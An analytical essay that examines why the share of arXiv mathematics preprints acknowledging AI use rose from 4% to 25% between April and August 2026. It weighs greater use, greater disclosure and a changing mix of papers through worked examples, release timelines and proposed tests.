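If authors disclosed AI use in half of the preprints they made with it in both April and August 2026, the rise in the acknowledged share from 4% to 25% would mean that AI use grew from 8% of mathematics preprints to 50%. If AI was instead used in half of all preprints in both months, use would not have grown, and the disclosure rate would have risen from 8% to 50%. Use and disclosure could also have each grown by a factor of 2.5, which together would produce the 6.25-fold rise in the acknowledged share.

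| What grew | Use, April to August | Disclosure rate, April to August |
|---|---|---|
| Only use | 8% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Only disclosure | 50% to 50% | 8% to 50% |
| Both, by the same factor | 20% to 50% | 20% to 50% |

Abrishami's two shares fit every row equally well, so we need other evidence to choose between them. A third possibility is that the mix of papers changed because people who rely on AI posted many more while everyone else posted at the same rate as before.

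The disclosure rate can also rise without authors becoming more candid. Suppose that in both months 40% of preprints involve AI only for reading or language, and that one in twenty of these mentions it. Suppose too that AI helps with the mathematics in 4% of April's preprints and 46% of August's, and that half of these mention it. April then has 2 + 2 = 4 acknowledgments per 100 preprints, and August has 2 + 23 = 25. Use has roughly doubled, from 44% to 86%, while the disclosure rate has more than tripled, from 9% to 29%. Judging by those rates alone, most of the rise in acknowledgments would seem to come from greater disclosure. In this example, the disclosure rate rose only because AI helped with the mathematics in more papers, and mathematicians are more likely to think that kind of help worth mentioning.

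### The models mathematicians could get

Mathematicians already had capable models in April. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models had tended to be weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had almost closed that gap by mid-May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Enomoto used to find a counterexample, was also available before the summer.

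Claude Fable 5 came out in June. On 12 June, Epoch AI reported that it led the new version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The same day, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). So mathematicians had Fable 5 for less than two weeks in June and then continuously from July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got clearance for a wider release in July.

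| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May | An internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | News |
| 14 May | arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI output becomes public | Rule |
| 2 June | A working group publishes the Leiden Declaration | Norm |
| June, by the 12th | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | Tool |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 | Tool |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Tool |
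| July | OpenAI gets clearance to release GPT-5.6 | Tool |
| July | Claude Fable finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | News |
| 1 August | OpenAI announces ten results from an internal version of Astra | News |

A model's release date is only the earliest date anyone could have used it. Some mathematicians buy access at once. Neckrasov, the Brandeis graduate student, told Understanding AI that he pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts. Others wait until their employer provides access. The physicist Emil Martinec said in a blog comment this summer that he had been working with Claude only since his university bought a site licence a few weeks earlier. Such licences can spread AI use even in months when no new model comes out.

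Research also takes time, so a new tool should raise the acknowledged share gradually. Enomoto's sixty-page paper, dated 21 August, relied on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a long paper can reach arXiv less than three months after a new model's release, but few mathematicians work that fast. A new disclosure rule or a change in attitudes could raise the share within days, because an author can add an AI statement in a minute.

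### When the rise happened

Epoch AI's monthly figures are the obvious comparison for these dates. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* provides a rougher check. It found disclosures in 11% of the mathematics papers posted between 1 March and 20 August. The average over that period depends on how the share rose from 4% to 25%. The calculation below assumes a share of 3% in March and the same number of papers every day.

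| Path | Average share, 1 March to 20 August |
|---|---|
| Same growth factor every month | 9.8% |
| Straight line from April to August | 11.8% |
| 5% in May, then 25% from 1 June | 13.8% |
| 5% in May and June, then 25% from 1 July | 10.4% |
| 5% from May to July, then 25% from 1 August | 6.8% |

The last path gives a share well below the observed 11%. If the two counts measure the same thing, many of the new acknowledgments appeared before August, and OpenAI's announcement on 1 August came too late to be the main cause. A jump at the start of June also fits poorly, which is some evidence against the Leiden Declaration having a large immediate effect. A steady climb and a jump around 1 July, when Fable 5 came back, both fit.

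The comparison between the two counts is the weak point in this argument. If *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* used a search that caught 1.6 times as many acknowledgments as Epoch AI's, a late jump would be consistent with both counts.

Evidence from theoretical physics suggests that a change may have begun before June. *HEP-TH and AI* (Woit, 2026) reports that new papers in hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics, were running about a third above earlier years in mid-2026 and 49% above in August. One commenter cited a monthly analysis in which the sharp rise began between April and May. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 can't have started a rise that began then, although they may have sped it up. Physicists use AI differently from mathematicians, though. Several commenters on Woit's post praised it for numerical work, which matters less in most of pure mathematics.

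### Could use have stayed the same?

The best evidence that AI use grew is the share of papers crediting AI with a substantial research contribution, which Abrishami put at 6% in August. If AI use had been the same in April, in amount and in kind, AI would have contributed substantially to about 6% of April's preprints too. But authors acknowledged AI use of any sort in only 4% of those. Even if all these acknowledgments described a substantial contribution, authors would have failed to disclose one in a third of the papers that had one. If only about a quarter of the acknowledgments described one, as in August, authors would have failed to disclose it in five out of six.

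That would be a lot of undisclosed AI contributions. It would also mean that April's models were already doing as much of the research as August's, although Etingof thought in May that models were weak at original arguments. The argument depends on how accurately Epoch AI's models identify substantial contributions. If the true figure for August were 4.4%, as in one of the earlier examples of misclassification, the minimum share of papers that don't disclose their AI use would fall from a third to about a tenth.

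Understanding AI's interviews at the International Congress of Mathematicians in late July suggest that use was common by then but mostly modest. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians were optimistic about AI in their own work, and a fair number said it had already helped them in limited ways. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule) with unusual properties, which Castillo-Ramirez said would have been very difficult to find even with a computer program. The automaton was one piece of a larger project. An author might well acknowledge help like that, but Epoch AI might well not call it substantial.

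Growth in use can't easily explain the whole rise either. If the disclosure rate stayed constant, August's figure alone implies that at most 16% of papers used AI in April. De Bie's mid-September count, in which 40% of papers acknowledged AI use, lowers that limit to 10%, assuming its two categories were typical. That 10% would have to include papers that used AI only for a literature search or to correct punctuation. It seems too low for the spring of 2026, when chatbots had been available for more than three years.

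So the overall disclosure rate for AI use almost certainly rose, though the rate for help with the mathematics may not have. The example with 4% and 46% shows that a large shift toward mathematical help would be enough to raise the overall rate, and AI was getting better at that kind of help.

### Results from models nobody could use

Some of the summer's most famous results came from models that the public could not use, so their announcement gave mathematicians no new tool. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with an internal model, and an internal version of Astra produced the ten results of 1 August. 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект навсегда изменил математику* described Astra as still unreleased more than a week later.

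Such news could still raise both use and disclosure. Sceptics might try the available models, and people who had been using AI for months might decide that it was now respectable to admit it. The unit distance result was well placed to have this effect, since the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the conjecture arguably the best known problem in discrete geometry.

De Bie's emails show how news can prompt authors to disclose AI use. De Bie mentioned the previous week's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations and gave AI's growing impact as the reason for asking authors to add a statement. De Bie received 33 replies, and the authors who promised to add a statement had not changed their papers or their use of AI. De Bie sent these emails after August, but colleagues, editors and supervisors could have made similar requests earlier in the summer.

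The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map, is a mixed case. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample in higher dimensions. Mathematicians could subscribe to a model in that family, so the news also publicized a tool they could get.

Publicity can also make people more reluctant to disclose AI use. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported that 25 leading mathematicians signed an open letter in September describing a "general threat to intellectual work". They complained of rushed announcements and raised questions of plagiarism. Some authors might agree with the letter and use AI less, while others might keep using it but mention it less for fear of criticism from the signatories.

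### What new rules could have done

arXiv's duty to report significant AI use dates from 2023, so it can't explain a change between April and August 2026 unless authors suddenly began to notice it. They had some reason to. ETV Bharat (2026) dates Thomas Dietterich's posts about the one-year ban to 14 May, and the Leiden Declaration followed less than three weeks later. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, covered the two together and mentioned the Declaration's call for full disclosure. The timing suits the disclosure explanation about as well as it suits the new models, which is unhelpful.

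A rough calculation suggests that the signatories' own papers could explain only part of the rise. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counted 32,944 mathematics papers in 173 days, or about 5,800 a month. The Declaration had about 3,300 signatories by the end of July. If each posted two papers a year and none wrote with another signatory, they would account for about 550 papers a month, or 9.5% of the total. If half of those papers involved AI, and signatories disclosed it only because they had signed, the acknowledged share would rise by a little under 5 points. The actual rise was 21 points. Signatories may also have persuaded others, and many people follow a norm without signing anything.

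Statements that *no* AI was used are better evidence of a disclosure norm, because more AI use can't produce them. De Bie found six, compared with 85 papers that had no statement. Some of those 85 probably involved AI, but even if half did, only about 12% of the papers made without AI said so. By mid-September, then, mathematicians often reported AI use but did not generally include an AI statement whether or not they had used it. That fits better with a rise in AI use than with a new disclosure rule that everyone was following.

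Two other signs of the Declaration's influence would be easy to look for. A search for the section heading it recommends would find the papers that followed it most closely. The Declaration also covers ordinary mathematical software, so if the new norm caused much of the rise, acknowledgments of computer algebra systems should have become more common over the same months. If they stayed flat while AI acknowledgments multiplied, greater use of AI is the likelier cause.

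### How extra papers raise the share

Suppose mathematicians post 1,000 papers in April and acknowledge AI in 40 of them. In August the same people post another 1,000 and again acknowledge AI in 40, but other people post 280 more, all of which acknowledge AI. The share rises from 4% to 25% (320 out of 1,280), although the original group has changed nothing.

The number of extra papers needed depends heavily on how many of them acknowledge AI. If a share *a* of them does, then

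**extra papers, as a share of the original number = (0.25 − 0.04) / (*a* − 0.25)**

| Share of extra papers acknowledging AI | Extra papers needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 25% or less | No number is enough |

These extra papers count as more use in the calculation of use and disclosure, because a larger share of papers involves AI. But in this example, the mathematicians all work exactly as they did in April.

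arXiv as a whole has certainly grown fast. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second about two. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* adds 26,646 for September 2025, which means that growth sped up from 30% in the first of those two years to 51% in the second.

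The number of mathematics papers probably grew more slowly than the total. The Insider reported that the artificial intelligence section, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in two years while the others doubled. The others must have grown slightly less than that, because the total didn't quite double. 24 Канал reported a sharp recent increase in mathematics papers but gave no number.

If the number of mathematics preprints doubled in two years at a steady rate, it grew by about 12% between April and August. At arXiv's overall annual growth rate of 51%, it would have grown by about 15%. With 15% more papers, the share would rise from 4% to only 16.5% even if every extra paper acknowledged AI, and to 10% if half of them did. Extra papers could therefore account for a good part of the rise but probably not all of it, unless growth was concentrated in those four months.

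It may have been. According to the corrected figures in Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…*, hep-th submissions were 13% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, and 49% higher in August than a year earlier. Adjusted for the usual seasonal pattern, they grew about 32% between January and August. The same growth in mathematics would exceed the 28% in the top row of the table. But that row also assumes that every extra paper acknowledges AI, and Woit saw relatively few hep-th papers that advertised a dependence on it. He hadn't counted them, and physicists may be less forthcoming than mathematicians, but his observation is a reason not to assume that *a* is close to 100%.

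Woit's first hep-th count showed 1,137 papers for January, up 73% from 659 a year earlier. The search had sorted papers by the date they were last modified, and sorting by original submission date reduced the rise to 13%. Anyone who counts mathematics submissions could make the same mistake, particularly now that authors are revising old papers to add AI statements.

### Newcomers and prolific authors

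Little of the evidence about who sends the extra papers is specific to mathematics. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author per month across open-access repositories. Dietterich, quoted by The Insider, said a relatively small share of authors sends many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. RMF24 reported that people outside academia now generate mathematics papers with AI and post them on arXiv.

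Output per author can rise even if the number of papers doesn't. Brand found that output per author on arXiv had risen since November 2022 mostly because teams of co-authors had grown. If 100 people write 50 papers in pairs, each is an author of one paper, but if they write the same 50 in groups of four, each is an author of two. Larger teams would also make it more likely that at least one author of a paper used AI, but team sizes are unlikely to have changed much in four months.

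arXiv's moderators reject some of the extra papers, and Data & Society reported that the site's rejection rates had climbed sharply since 2023. Rejected papers never become preprints, so submission totals overstate how much the mix of preprints changed. A few AI-generated papers may also go elsewhere, such as to Hexagon, a new site for "pre-preprints" that still need checking.

Other authors may be posting sooner. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* reported in October that some researchers were publishing prematurely to avoid being scooped by AI. If mathematicians did this in August, and the papers they rushed out were mostly AI-assisted, that month's share would be higher and later months' shares would be lower.

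On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. This came too late to affect the figures for April to August, but it helps test whether very prolific submitters caused much of the rise. If they did, October's share should have fallen or at least grown more slowly. For example, if 100 people had each been uploading five mathematics papers a month, all acknowledging AI, and the overall share was 30% of 5,800 papers, the cap would remove 300 of their 500 papers and lower the share to about 26%.

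The test is imperfect because a paper counts only against the cap of the author who uploads it, so a team of four can still post eight papers a month. arXiv's total rose by another 4% in October, which suggests that the heaviest submitters either found other uploaders or had never accounted for much of the total.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about an eighth as many as mathematicians were posting to arXiv in a month. Anyone reporting a count for October has to make clear whether it includes any of OpenAI's papers.

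### Following the same authors

The best way to test whether the share rose because the papers were different is to follow the same people. For example, a researcher could take everyone who posted a mathematics preprint in 2024 and compare how often they acknowledged AI in April and August 2026. Suppose these authors wrote 80% of August's papers and acknowledged AI in 20% of them, while newcomers acknowledged it in 45% of theirs. The overall share would be 16 + 9 = 25%. Without the newcomers it would have been 20%, so they would account for 5 points of the 21-point rise. arXiv could help identify newcomers, since it requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established researcher and so should have records of them.

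Following the same authors wouldn't separate use from disclosure. The AI statements may provide part of the answer, because many of them name a model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, weren't available to mathematicians in April. If most of August's acknowledgments named models like these, the new tools would look like an important cause of the rise, although some authors would have used an older model otherwise. If most named models that were already available in April, the case for a change in habits or in willingness to disclose AI use would be stronger. De Bie's published list of statements would be a quick place to start, at least for September.

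A survey could measure both AI use and disclosure directly if it asked about particular papers. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed early-career researchers only once, after the rise, and asked about their work in general. A better survey would pick random preprints from April and August and ask their authors, anonymously, what AI did for each paper and whether they mentioned it. About 385 answers for each month would give the share using AI to within 5 percentage points. If one author in five replied, that would take roughly 1,900 emails for each month. People who hid their AI use might be the least likely to answer, and some authors may no longer remember what they used in April.

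Papers that appear to contain AI writing can help distinguish more use from more disclosure without relying on anyone's memory. The online survey of arXiv mathematics papers scores their prose for signs of AI writing. If the share of high-scoring papers with a disclosure rose between April and August, that would suggest that authors became more open about AI drafting. If that share stayed flat while high-scoring papers became more common, AI drafting itself increased.
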